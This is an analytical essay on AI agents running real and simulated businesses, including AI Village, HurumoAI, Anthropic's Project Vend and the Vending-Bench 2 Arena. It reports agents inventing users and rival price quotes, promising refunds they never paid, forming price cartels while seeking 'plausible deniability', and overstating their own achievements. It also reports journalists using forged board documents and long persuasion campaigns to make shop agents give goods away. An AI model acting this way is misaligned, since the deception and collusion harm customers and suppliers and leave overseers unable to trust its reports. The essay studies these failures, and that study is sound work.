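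The next day two administrators stepped in. One, Zak, told Gemini that it was misclicking because it was misusing the tool that finds an element's position on the screen. They also restarted its computer. Gemini uploaded its bear T-shirt with about five days to spare. Like Gemini 2.0 Flash in the first simulation, it recovered after a correction, but the restart came at the same time, so it isn't clear which helped.

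The belief lasted because Gemini kept notes. Tekofsky explains that it logged repeated errors in its memory and came to expect the next misclick to be a bug too. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* recounts that a year later the same agent, still with the same memory, wrote a manifesto offering what it called "irrefutable proof" of an adversary in its computer. The organisers asked the other agents to help. According to AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), those agents persuaded Gemini to run basic network tests, which disproved the theory, and Gemini retracted it that afternoon.

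The Village has only ever had one Gemini 2.5 Pro, so although persistence over a year would normally suggest something stable in the model, the pattern may be specific to that copy. Tekofsky asks whether a fresh copy would develop it too, and nobody has published that comparison. She calls the project "an existence proof, not a controlled experiment," and recommends caution about generalising from it. The despair of two older Gemini models in Andon Labs' simulation is some evidence that the Gemini family shares the tendency, but Gemini 3 Pro, which joined the Village later, carried on through setbacks without distress.

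### Looking for bugs as a goal in itself

During the store contest, investigating a broken button served the agents' goal, since they couldn't sell a product without publishing it. The better evidence for displacement comes from the weeks after the contest. In late August the organisers told the agents to pursue whatever they liked, and they spent most of the week documenting "platform bugs" that were probably their own mistakes. In September they were supposed to hold debates, but AI Digest reports that they abandoned these to document bugs, even though Adam repeatedly told them to focus on debating. By the agents' own count, 48% of the bugs could not be reproduced.

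This activity does well on several of the six tests. It began as a means to a goal, and it continued after the goals changed and after explicit reminders. Checking which bugs could be reproduced also took some competence. Several agents took part, but they don't count as repeated runs because they shared a chat, where Gemini's complaints had led others to doubt their own computers.

The published evidence doesn't show what the agents thought the bug reports were for. If they believed that broken software would ruin any debate, documenting the faults still served the assigned goal, however badly. The published evidence for the September episode is also mostly one sentence, again by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The episode is the Village's best candidate for subgoal displacement, but a full reading of the logs could easily overturn that interpretation.

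o3 had another distraction. Tekofsky writes that it regularly abandoned assigned goals to work on spreadsheets, and that GPT-5, from the same developer, did so too, sometimes for weeks. Such habits differed by developer more than by assignment. The Claude agents exaggerated their achievements and the Gemini agents assumed that systems were broken. This suggests that the spreadsheets owed something to training, whatever use they had when o3 first opened one. With a single copy of each model, though, a shared quirk could also be a coincidence.

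### A start-up with no product

Ratliff made HurumoAI for his podcast, Shell Game. He and his technical adviser, the Stanford student Maty Bohacek, built the company on Lindy AI, a commercial platform for making agents. Among the agents, Kyle Law was chief executive, Megan Flores ran sales and marketing, Ash Roy ran technology, Jennifer Naro ran human resources and Tyler Talmadge was a junior sales associate. The company did not yet have a product to sell.

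Each agent acted only when triggered, for example by an email or a Slack message. It decided whether a response was necessary, consulted its memory, carried out any task in the message and replied. Finally, it added a summary to its memory, a Google document.

The agents' prompts gave them roles at a start-up, but according to the published account, nobody had given them a profit target or any other measurable goal by the time of the offsite. This makes displacement hard to establish, because an observer has no clear assigned goal to compare their behaviour with.

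### The offsite

One Monday in June, Ratliff asked in the company's social channel what everyone had done at the weekend. As Shell Game's *Outdoor Debugging* (2025) recounts, several agents claimed to have been hiking near San Francisco. Kyle said he had been working but should perhaps schedule some "outdoor debugging sessions." Ratliff said this sounded like an offsite in the making.

He was joking, but the agents began to plan it. They proposed a poll on dates, a shared document of routes, and code reviews at scenic overlooks. Ratliff tried to contain the discussion by asking Kyle for a spreadsheet of options. Kyle agreed, and Tyler asked him about its progress, but no spreadsheet appeared because Ratliff had forgotten to give the agents the ability to make one.

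Ratliff then logged off for two hours. When he returned, the agents had exchanged more than 150 messages about the trip. He asked them to stop, and they discussed his request. They stopped only when they had used up the $30 of credits he had loaded onto the platform.

The simplest explanation is that any message in the channel triggered the agents, including one telling them to be quiet. If each of an agent's four colleagues answers a given message with probability *p*, one message produces 4*p* replies on average. The conversation therefore tends to grow if *p* is above 1/4, and for it to die out, each agent would have had to ignore more than three messages in four. Their instructions let them stop if no response was needed, but models trained as assistants rarely decide that none is needed. HurumoAI's agents also sent polite replies to spam.

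This arrangement makes it hard to use Ratliff's pleas as a test of whether the agents would return to their work. An agent that intended to obey might reply that it would stop, and that reply would trigger the others. Something similar happened on early voice calls, when Ratliff told Kyle to stop talking and Kyle answered that he was stopping, then asked what was next on the agenda.

A little evidence points the other way. In a clip at the end of the episode, Tyler telephones Jennifer and mentions that he is helping to coordinate a team hike for the first weekend in July. So the plan outlasted its original conversation, presumably because it was in his memory. But it came up as small talk between two agents that had already invented weekends for themselves, and the episode gives no sign that either acted on it. The agents had no tool for making a spreadsheet, so the missing one isn't fair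 evidence of incompetence. Megan and Tyler ran on the same model with the same settings and answered Kyle's remark in almost identical words, so the agents' agreement didn't amount to several independent votes for hiking.

The fix also suggests that the agents did not have a displaced goal. Bohacek wrote a program that made them take turns in meetings and limited the number of turns. Ratliff did not need to persuade them that a product mattered more than a hike. An eight-turn meeting of four agents cost about 40 cents, and after about a dozen meetings they had a concept for a logo. They eventually built an app called Sloth Surf, which browses the web for people who are tempted to procrastinate. The offsite therefore looks like the result of trained helpfulness in a scaffold that let each reply trigger another. Unlike the messages in Andon Labs' "nuclear payment" crisis, the agents' language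 stayed cheerful and on topic until the money ran out.

A clearer case of incoherence at HurumoAI came from changing the agents' temperature, which controls how unpredictable a model's word choices are. Ratliff raised it from 0.85 to 1.5 to get bolder ideas for the logo, and the agents began to talk nonsense about chicken soup authors. They made sense again when he lowered it to about 1.1. The agents had the same jobs throughout, so their goals did not cause the nonsense.

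Ratliff owned the company, prompted the offsite incident with a joke, and tells the story to an audience that hopes to be entertained. The incident happened once, while he was still testing the system, and he later changed the prompts and often swapped the models. In Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026), he warns that without an experiment's full prompt nobody can tell an agent's own behaviour from "a stage play." His warning applies to his own company too, because he told the agents to act like start-up employees and the podcast gives only parts of their instructions.

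### Two hundred imaginary users

The agents also reported work they had not done. One told Ratliff that the company had carried out user testing and had 200 users, but both claims were invented. In Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, he estimates, apparently without having counted, that about 10% of what they told him was made up.

Pretending to make progress could be a displaced subgoal, if an agent had come to value its owner's approval above the company. Ratliff's account of the agents' memories suggests a simpler explanation. He gave Kyle only a basic role, and when he asked about Kyle's background, Kyle gave a plausible but false answer, saying he had studied at Stanford and worked at two earlier start-ups. The system saved this to Kyle's memory, and Kyle read it before later conversations and repeated it. Each repetition added another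 entry supporting the false belief. Kyle's memory grew to about 300 pages.

The same process could lead agents to treat an invented user test as part of the company's history, although Ratliff doesn't trace where the claim of 200 users first appeared. In the Village, o3 made up placeholder data when it couldn't find real data, then forgot that it was fake. Before the store contest, it had imagined a list of 93 contacts and convinced the other agents that the list existed, which wasted more than eight hours of their time.

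Tekofsky's team searched 109,000 summaries of the Village agents' reasoning for deliberate lies. They found 64 cases, about one per 1,700 summaries, in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did so. That count is a minimum, because agents may also deceive without writing down that they mean to. But the other false claims the team describes came with no stated intention to deceive. If an agent's memory contains a false entry saying it has 200 users, reminding the agent to be honest won't correct the error, and someone has to delete the entry.

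## Late 2025: an AI chief executive with sales targets

Better records were also the main fix at Anthropic's office shop, where Claudius had lost money in the spring partly because it did not know what its goods cost. Over the rest of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs changed nearly everything about the shop except its purpose. Anthropic published the results that December as phase two of Project Vend, though it says the phases have no clear boundary because the changes were gradual.

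### A bigger shop with two new agents

Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic did not train either model as a shopkeeper or add new defences against trickery, so most of the other changes were to the scaffold. Claudius got a customer-management system that tracked buyers, suppliers and orders. Its inventory now always showed the price it had paid for each item. It could compare suppliers in a web browser, set itself reminders, and create payment links to collect a customer's money before ordering. It still could not pay for goods itself, so a human checked every purchase.

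The shop, which Claudius named "Vendings and Stuff," also grew. San Francisco got a second machine, and New York and London got their first. More customers meant more simultaneous conversations, and Backlund explains in Latent Space that a single agent served people badly when it had to jump between ten Slack threads. Andon Labs therefore ran several branches of Claudius in parallel. Each branch worked from its own thread and shared some memory with the others, so customers still seemed to be dealing with one shopkeeper.

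Claudius was also joined by two other AI agents. Clothius designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other custom merchandise. Seymour Cash was the chief executive, and its job was to get Claudius to prioritize making money.

The finances improved a great deal, and weeks of loss largely disappeared, according to Anthropic. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes Anthropic's chart of weekly results, which shows heavy losses in April and May and a profit every week from October. In November, Logan Graham of Anthropic told CBS News that Claudius had "lost quite a bit of money." This is consistent with the chart, since the profits from October may not have covered the spring losses.

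### What Cash asked for

Andon Labs added a chief executive because, according to Petersson, Claudius did not put the finances first. When people asked for something free, it said yes, as a helpful assistant would. So Andon Labs prompted a second agent, Cash, very forcefully to put profit first. Cash could set objectives through a tool, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sale at a loss, and Claudius had to report to it in a Slack channel for the two of them.

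These objectives are proxy metrics, and each has an obvious loophole. An agent can sell 100 items by charging a cent for each, and it can avoid every loss-making sale by selling nothing. The two objectives work much better together, though an agent could still meet both by selling 100 items at cost.

One of Cash's messages to Claudius set a revenue target of $15,000 for the third quarter and a rule against "pricing under 50% margin." The combination was sensible, because $15,000 in sales at a 50% margin leaves $7,500 for other costs and profit. The rule was also ambitious, because it required charging at least twice what each item cost.

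The shop did not apply the rule to all its products. According to The Decoder, Anthropic-branded stress balls, the most popular custom product, had a margin of just over 40%, while hats with the shop's own name on them lost 50%. Anthropic is not entirely sure why the hats were so cheap.

Cash's arithmetic was nearly right. It praised Claudius for taking $408.75 that day, or 208% of target, which implies a daily target of about $197. It correctly gave revenue so far, $2,649.20, as 17.7% of $15,000. But it put the remaining gap at $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80. Cash's figure would match revenue of $2,712.75, so it may have taken the revenue and the gap from different moments. The $63.55 error is about 0.5% of the gap and would not have changed any decision.

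The message ended by telling Claudius to "Build the empire." Despite this grand language about a small fridge, Cash's decisions do not show it chasing revenue at any cost.

### Fewer discounts, more refunds

After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic points out that refunds and credits gave up the entire revenue from a sale, whereas a discount gives up only part of it.

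Cash also ruled on Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently. It refused more than 100 of them and approved about eight times as many, which implies more than 900 requests and an approval rate of about 89%. Some of these customers may have deserved leniency, for instance because their order never came, but Cash was still a weak check on Claudius's requests.

The chief executive blocked only 11% of requests, so its refusals are also unlikely to have caused the 80% fall in discounts, unless nearly all of the refusals concerned discounts. Claudius probably proposed fewer discounts, either in response to the new rules or because customers had stopped asking.

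Did the losses simply move to a column for which nobody had set a target? Both of the objectives that Anthropic quotes, and the margin rule, concern sales. A refund comes after the sale, and a store credit comes before the next one, so an agent could hand out either without breaking a rule about prices. The total effect depends on how common each kind of generosity was beforehand, and Anthropic published only the changes. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that every item sells for $10 and every discount is 25%:

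| | Number before | Revenue given up before | Number after | Revenue given up after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts | 100 | $250 | 20 | $50 |
| Free items | 10 | $100 | 5 | $50 |
| Refunds | 10 | $100 | 30 | $300 |
| Store credits | 10 | $100 | 20 | $200 |
| Total | | $550 | | $600 |

Here, the shop gives up slightly more than it did before Cash arrived, despite the large fall in discounts. If it had started with five refunds and five credits instead of ten of each, the total would have fallen from $450 to $350.

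Some of the extra refunds may have come from the payment links rather than from generosity. The links let Claudius collect money in advance, which it then had to return whenever an order fell through. The business was also growing, so if Anthropic counted refunds without dividing by sales, the number would have risen anyway. Neither explains why Cash approved eight out of nine requests for leniency.

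If Cash had come to value revenue for its own sake, or had been devoted to profit, it should have resisted refunds and credits, because they reduce both. It rarely did, so its targets seem to have had little effect on its behavior. Goodhart's law doesn't explain much here either, because Cash mostly just quoted its measures rather than trying to improve them.

Backlund's description of the two agents supports this. He says Cash was tough at first and watched the margins. Claudius would reply that a particular customer was in a difficult situation and should get a discount, and Cash would agree to make an exception. After enough messages, the two held the same opinion. Graham told CBS News that they negotiated until they settled on a price for the employee. This would mostly have given Claudius more chances to argue for the customer, although it sounds like a check on Claudius.

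Trained helpfulness explains this better than subgoal displacement does. When a rule forbids discounts, an agreeable model finds another way to say yes. No published message shows Cash adopting refunds as a way to earn customers' loyalty. Giving it a target for refunds as well would have been a good test. If refunds had then fallen and free delivery had tripled, that would have suggested a general habit of giving things away, which a rule against one kind of concession doesn't remove.

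### Twelve hours of congratulation

Some mornings, the staff found that Cash and Claudius had been writing to each other all night. In one exchange, Cash announced "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE" and reported going from $0 to $527 "+infinite pipeline across 4 continents" in 12 hours and 47 minutes, although the shop had machines on only two continents. Claudius called this the absolute pinnacle of achievement, repeated the metrics and said it had 27 notes chronicling the journey.

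The messages still looked like sales reports after they had lost most of their content. Displacement is at least conceivable here, because reporting to the chief executive began as a means to better results and seems to have become the goal. But the messages did nothing well, since they won no customers and contained no plan, and by the end the agents were sending each other strings of emojis. Andon Labs once grouped all the agents' messages by similarity of meaning, and one group was labeled something like "religious" and "existential."

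Anthropic's models show the same drift into mysticism when they are not running a shop, a tendency Bowman and Fish discuss in *Claude Finds God*. An online forum post, *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, citing Anthropic's documentation, says it occurs in about 100% of open-ended conversations between two copies of Claude 4. Sales targets therefore cannot be the cause. The scaffold gave two copies of a model a private channel and nothing to do at night, and they drifted as other copies had, each amplifying the other in the way Andon Labs had already seen in its office machines.

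Messages that serve no goal are incoherent, but this kind of incoherence is unusually predictable. Copies of a model share a tendency, so they go wrong in the same way without pursuing any goal. The messages also did little damage. The agents wasted tokens at hours when few people were buying snacks, and more forceful prompting eventually stopped them.

### Onions, a guard and an election

Most of the daytime mistakes began with someone's suggestion. A product engineer asked Claudius whether it would agree now on a price for a large amount of onions in January. Cash called the idea brilliant and worked out terms. It found wholesale prices of $0.50 to $0.80 a pound and used the midpoint, $0.65, which came to $260 for 400 pounds. The engineer would buy the onions himself in January. If they cost more than $260, the shop would pay him the difference, and if they cost less, he would pay the shop.

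This was a futures contract, and the Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans futures contracts on onions. When another employee mentioned the law, Cash cancelled the plan and apologised for its "initial overreach." Being told about the law was enough to make Cash stop, so ignorance is a good explanation for why the plan was illegal.

It does not explain why Cash liked the deal. At $0.80 a pound the shop would have owed the engineer $60, and at $0.50 he would have owed the shop $60. If $0.65 was a fair estimate, the shop could expect only to break even on average, so an agent looking for profit would have charged a fee for taking on the risk. Cash had meanwhile told Claudius to insist on a 50% margin for snacks. Cash seems to have treated the proposal as a request to fulfil, much as Claudius did with its concierge service in the spring.

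An employee reported seeing several people take things from the fridge without paying. Claudius asked what they had taken so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, although nobody knew who they were. It then tried to hire the employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When someone objected that it had no authority to hire anyone, it said the chief executive would have to approve the appointment anyway.

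Stopping theft is a reasonable subgoal for a shop, but the guard would have cost too much. Even at that illegal wage, 40 hours a week would have come to $400, almost all of the takings from the day Cash had celebrated. Claudius dropped the plan as soon as someone challenged it, so it had not acquired a lasting new goal. It was wrong about its powers and hadn't worked out whether the guard was worth paying for.

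The oddest of these episodes happened before Cash became chief executive. Andon Labs asked Claudius to hold a vote on the new chief executive's name. An employee called Mihir proposed "Big Dawg," and a colleague claimed, without evidence, that their whole part of the organisation had voted for it, which Claudius accepted. The colleague then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir," and Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive of the business.

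Petersson also recalls that one voter persuaded Claudius that he was speaking to Tim Cook, the head of Apple, and that every Apple employee supported his suggestion, which gave it 164,000 votes. Claudius called this revolutionary for democracy. Petersson says the winner convinced Claudius that the vote was about who should run the company, got his friends to vote for him and resigned the next day, while Anthropic says the project's overseers had to take control back. In both accounts, Claudius counted whatever votes people told it about.

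Claudius was trying to run an election without a list of voters, and all of this could have happened without it acquiring a new goal. An ordinary online poll with one vote per employee, not a reminder about profit, would have prevented the result.

### Which repairs worked

Anthropic counts making Claudius follow set procedures among the most effective changes. In the spring, Claudius had tended to answer requests immediately with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. The new prompts made it check both with its research tools first. Prices rose and waits grew longer, which customers noticed. One asked on Slack why they had just spent $15 on 120 grams of Swedish Fish, a chewy sweet.

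The best evidence about the earlier losses is that Claudius raised its prices once it had the cost figures and an instruction to use them. This suggests that much of the loss on things like tungsten cubes came from quoting prices without knowing the costs. If Claudius had valued happy customers above profit, looking up an item's cost would have given it no reason to charge more. The cubes are not a pure test, however. The shop later made money on some types, but that became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser engraver and could put logos on them itself.

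Anthropic concludes that bureaucracy matters, because checklists give an organisation a memory. The officials Merton described remembered the rule but forgot its purpose. For an agent that forgets both, as Claudius did, a rule in the permanent instructions is a clear improvement.

Dividing the work also helped. Clothius sold merchandise at a decent profit, except on hats, and Claudius could concentrate on food and drink. This suggests overload was another cause of the earlier mistakes. When one agent handles every kind of request in one stream of text, it has more chances to lose track of a price or a promise. Overload remains a problem, as the muddled orders for the June 2026 conference show.

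The effect of better prompts on discounts is harder to interpret, because a firm instruction that stays in the context window should reduce discounts whether they come from trained helpfulness or a mildly displaced goal. Anthropic also says that employees had mostly stopped haggling and were trying other tricks, such as buying gold bars below market price or getting Claudius to end every message with a particular emoji.

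Adding Cash as chief executive was the repair that failed, and Anthropic suspects that the shop made money in spite of it. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots, which made it less useful as a second opinion. If a customer's sad story persuaded both of them, consulting Cash added little but delay. The failure is therefore more evidence that the generosity came from the model. Claudius's history in the shop, with its regulars and old discount codes, can't be the whole cause, because Cash had none of that history and its prompt discouraged generosity, yet it still gave in.

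The pair later worked together better. By mid-2026, with a newer Sonnet model, Cash took on new projects such as a mystery box while Claudius handled daily requests. Claudius also quoted low prices less often, so it needed less supervision. Backlund describes a quarrel from this period in which Cash ordered Claudius to step away from a purchase that Cash wanted to make. Claudius had already started the checkout and did not see the message until it had finished. Cash replied that this was the third time Claudius had disobeyed and that they would have to talk about its job. Someone who saw only the order and the purchase would think Claudius had defied Cash, but it had just read the message late.

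Anthropic changed many things at once, which weakens all of this evidence. It released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025, just before the run of profitable weeks began, so a better model could explain some of the improvement that seemed to come from the tools and procedures. Running Sonnet 3.7 with the new tools, or Sonnet 4.5 with the old ones, would have helped separate the two effects. Anthropic instead gave Claudius a new set of customers.

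### The Wall Street Journal gets a free PlayStation

Anthropic's employees had grown used to the shop and were attacking it less, so the company set up a machine in the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal. The reporters tried the setups from both phases, first without an AI chief executive and then with one. Wilkins recounts what the reporters did to the machine in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*.

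Claudius started with $1,000 and the usual instruction to make a profit by selling popular products. At first, humans approved its orders, but later it could spend up to $80 without approval. It began well, telling one journalist that it would not order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions."

Then the newspaper opened the Slack channel to about 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, sent about 140 messages persuading Claudius to hold an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-For-All," a two-hour experiment in which everything in the machine would be free. Another staff member convinced it that charging for goods was against company policy, and everything stayed free. Claudius also bought wine, a live betta fish and the PlayStation. A console costs several times the $80 limit, so either a person approved that order or the limit had risen by then.

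Cash eventually stopped the promotion and said it would wait for sales to come in. Long responded with forged documents in which "the board" suspended Cash's powers and temporarily halted all for-profit vending. Cash resisted for a while, then accepted the documents, and everything was free again. The newspaper ended the trial after three weeks, with Claudius about $1,000 in debt. If that means a balance of minus $1,000, it had lost $2,000.

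The forged documents gave Cash a false belief about what its owners wanted. That is different from a change within the agent, although an agent giving away its entire stock looks like a clear case of a lost goal. A shop's owners are entitled to tell it to stop making a profit. If the board had really issued that order, Cash would have been right to obey, and an agent that kept charging would have been at fault. In the terms used for the other episodes, somebody had swapped the assigned goal for a counterfeit, and no subgoal had replaced it. The claim about company policy worked in the same way.

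The free-for-all is harder to excuse. Long began with an argument, and no owner had told Claudius to give up revenue. It advertised the event as a chance to "Experience pure supply and demand without price signals." That is an odd aim for a shop, and perhaps Claudius had come to care about the experiment. But persuading it took 140 messages, and Backlund had found with the earlier office machines that a story built up over ten or more messages usually succeeded. Similarly, Claudius had refused outright to buy a PlayStation and gave in only under pressure from people who wanted one. In both cases it came to agree with its customers, as it had with the discount codes in the spring.

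If someone had told Claudius and Cash that the documents were forged, then watched them for a week without the journalists, the agents' behavior would have shown whether giving things away had become an aim of its own. Cash's first intervention is the closest thing to such a test. Cash ended the free promotion and turned to sales and revenue, so at least one of the two agents still had the assigned goal before the forgery arrived.

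A counterfeit order also needs a different remedy from a displaced goal. Andon Labs could have made the agents accept instructions from the board only through a channel that customers can't use. This change to the scaffold would work however agreeable the model is, provided the agent can't make exceptions.

A newer agent did better against a forged document. Before the conference in June 2026, about 25 Fortune journalists tried to break the agent buying the supplies. One of them used Claude to write a fake letter on hotel letterhead, naming senior colleagues, to make a request look official. Lichtenberg reports that the agent refused it, along with requests for firearms and marijuana. Petersson said he was relieved, because it should not be that easy to get illegal goods from an AI. His comment also suggests that the comparison with the newsroom is imperfect, since even the first Claudius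 refused dangerous requests and had trouble refusing only requests for free snacks.

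## November 2025 to December 2026: simulated machines told to maximize their balance

Claudius and the other office agents lost money mainly because customers talked them into it. In November 2025, Andon Labs released a simulation full of characters who try to do the same, and it scores models only on the money they have left at the end. The newer models did much better than Claudius, but some of them lied to suppliers, withheld refunds and fixed prices with their rivals. The best model finished the year with an average of 31 times its starting money.

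### A year of difficult suppliers

Vending-Bench 2 keeps the $500 starting balance and $2 daily fee of the original Vending-Bench, but the agent runs a vending machine in San Francisco for a full simulated year. This takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages, whereas the original limited runs to 2,000.

Andon Labs also made the simulation harsher, drawing on its experience with real machines. Some suppliers ask absurd prices or try to change a deal after agreeing to it, and honest suppliers also bargain hard. Deliveries run late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and unhappy customers write in for refunds. To help the agent cope, Andon Labs gave it better tools for notes and reminders.

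The score is the bank balance at the end of the year. Unsold stock, which counted towards net worth in the original, no longer counts. The agent's stated primary goal is to maximize profits and this balance. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes a blunter instruction to do "whatever it takes." Neither wording mentions honesty, the law or customers who are owed money.

In the Arena, a version for several agents, each one runs its own machine at the same location. The agents can email one another, trade and cooperate, but Andon Labs scores them individually. Customers almost always buy from the cheapest machine. The goal is also slightly different. Under the instructions quoted in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a report on the model's abilities and safety), each agent should maximize its profits relative to its competitors'. After a year, only the most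 profitable agents may continue, and the others "will be shut down."

### Claude Opus 4.6 avoids refunds

In the early results, some agents were still too trusting. GPT-5.1 paid fraudulent suppliers before receiving any goods and overpaid heavily for soda, according to dvmblog's *Evaluating Long Horizon Agent Performance* (2026). These mistakes reflect false beliefs about who is honest and what a can should cost, and the agent was still trying to make money.

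Google's Gemini 3 Pro held the record of $5,478 until February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $8,018. BusinessDay's *Claude Opus 4.6 outperforms peers in business simulation using lies, cheat* gives GPT-5.2's result as $3,591.

Opus 4.6 was good at getting low prices, partly because it made things up. It told one supplier that it was ordering everything from them, more than 500 units a month. When the supplier offered a discount, the agent replied that other distributors were quoting $0.50 to $0.80 for a bag of chips. Inc., the business magazine, reports that Andon Labs found that the agent had invented these quotes. In another negotiation, the agent got a 40% price cut by falsely claiming to be loyal. On a can that costs $1.00 and sells for $1.50, that cut would raise the profit from 50 cents to 90 cents.

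Opus 4.6 also promised refunds that it did not pay. Manthorpe (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the model congratulated itself on saving hundreds of dollars through "refund avoidance." In the Arena, it organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. When the machine run by OpenAI's model ran short of Kit Kats, Opus 4.6 raised its own Kit Kat price by 75%.

These actions are not equally bad. Any shopkeeper may charge more when the shop next door runs out of chocolate. Agreeing on prices with a competitor is illegal in most countries, and promising a refund while intending to keep the money is dishonest. But all of these actions brought in money or avoided paying it out, which Claudius had found very hard to do.

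### GPT-5.5 pays them

Andon Labs next compared Claude Opus 4.7 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items, of which Opus 4.7 paid none and GPT-5.5 paid all. Opus 4.7, like its predecessor, invented price quotes from rival suppliers, while GPT-5.5 cited real prices. GPT-5.5 did join some price cartels, the only part of its conduct that worried Andon Labs.

The table compares the two with the Claude models that came before and after them. The balances are for agents playing alone.

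| Model | Average balance | Claims to suppliers | Refunds | Price agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Invented rival quotes | Promised some, then did not pay | Organised a cartel |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Invented rival quotes | Paid none | Formed cartels |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Cited real prices | Paid all | Joined some cartels |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival quotes | Paid almost none | Made and broke them |

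Playing alone, Opus 4.7 earned $3,413 more than GPT-5.5. Refunds probably explain only part of that gap. If each refund cost $3, 300 refunds would total $900. In the Arena, GPT-5.5 made more money than Opus 4.7 even though it refunded customers, so an agent could follow these instructions fairly honestly and still win.

### Opus 4.8 behaves better and earns less

Claude Opus 4.8, which followed in May 2026, still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports a much lower score and no other deception or power-seeking of the kind earlier models had shown.

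Honesty may partly explain why Opus 4.8 paid suppliers about twice as much as Opus 4.7 did, since an agent that won't invent a competing offer has less leverage in a negotiation. But most of its other problems had nothing to do with honesty. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, including more than $9,000 in a single run for an overpriced "membership." It also often left its machine mostly empty. In a post listed by Backlist, Petersson adds that Anthropic's system card for the model links its lower score to weak resistance to adversarial agents.

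Two of Opus 4.8's habits look more like subgoal displacement. It rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and built up a dozen overlapping notes, such as "biz_state" and "BUSINESS_STATE." Planning is a means to profit, but here it seemed to be displacing the work. However, the agent did much better when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort from "Max" to "High." At Max it used about five times as many reasoning tokens, so its context window filled faster and the software had to compress its history more than twice as often. The agent may have kept writing things down because it kept losing its memory. Andon Labs offers this as a hypothesis, and it would explain the improvement without any change of goal.

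The other habit looks more like displacement. In the Arena, Opus 4.8 priced its Coke well above its competitors' and would not lower the price even when sales stopped, writing about "premium positioning." A premium price is a means to profit, and the agent kept it after it had plainly stopped working, which meets a good part of the definition of displacement. But a premium price can take time to pay off in a real market, and the agent may not have known that Arena customers buy almost entirely on price. Telling it this would have been a fairer test than reminding it to make a profit. If it had still kept the price, that would have shown that it was pursuing premium positioning as a goal in itself.

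The reasons Opus 4.8 gave for behaving well are also a little discouraging. It declined one cartel because joining would be "risky and probably against the rules." It joined another after considering whether a rival could report it and deciding that the simulation did not forbid price coordination, and it raised its core drink prices by about 34%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had turned down collusion, saying that ethics mattered more than short-term gains. An agent that behaves well only because it fears being caught may stop when it thinks nobody is watching.

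### Fable 5 and the cartels

Some of the older behavior returned in June 2026 with Anthropic's next model, Claude Fable 5. The model falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor was quoting lower prices. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only agent that proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals. GPT-5.5 never did, although it had joined cartels in its earlier test.

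Because five runs are few, Andon Labs ran Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 another 12 times each in a different, internal business simulation. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4. If the two models were equally likely to collude, a gap at least this wide would still occur by chance about one time in ten (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.10), so the result supports the Arena finding but is not conclusive.

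Fable 5 also sent other agents roughly six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did, and the share about coordination was more than twice as high, which implies at least roughly 12 times as many coordination emails. Yet Fable 5 finished last in the Arena, which raises the possibility that making deals had become an end in itself.

The reasoning that Andon Labs quotes mostly supports the opposite view. When Fable 5 considered a cartel, it noted that the payoff "could be significant" and that higher prices would improve its margins. In one run, it first called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation," but later considered proposing an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization," with "plausible deniability."

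A model that had forgotten the rules would not have needed a euphemism. Andon Labs' explanation is that models learn bad behavior when training rewards it, but look for an excuse because they avoid thinking of themselves as bad. The published reasoning fits this explanation, though it can't show what happened in training.

### Opus 5 and the one-cent betrayal

In July 2026, Andon Labs put Claude Opus 5 in the Arena with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The agents wrote to each other under human names. They knew that their competitors were AI models but not which model each one was. They could also email reports to management, which always replied that it had received the report and might or might not act on it, but never acted on any.

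Сизов (2026) describes the first betrayal in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. All three agents were paying $1.50 for a bottled drink. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but said it would not report Sol, because Sol's conduct was competitive rather than fraudulent. When Opus 5 then matched the $2.14 price, Sol complained to management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus 5.

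A penny is enough to make this worthwhile. Suppose that the three machines sell 300 bottles a week between them and every customer picks the cheapest:

| Situation | Profit of the agent that cuts first | Profit of each rival |
|---|---|---|
| All three charge $2.15 | $65 | $65 |
| One charges $2.14 and the others $2.15 | $192 | $0 |
| All three charge $2.14 | $64 | $64 |
| A price war takes all three down to $1.60 | $10 | $10 |

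Breaking the agreement brings in an extra $127 in the first week. After that, it costs $1 a week if everyone settles at $2.14, but $55 a week if it starts a price war down to $1.60, which wipes out the gain in the third week of the war. Breaking the agreement is therefore a good way to make money only when rivals respond mildly or will make another deal.

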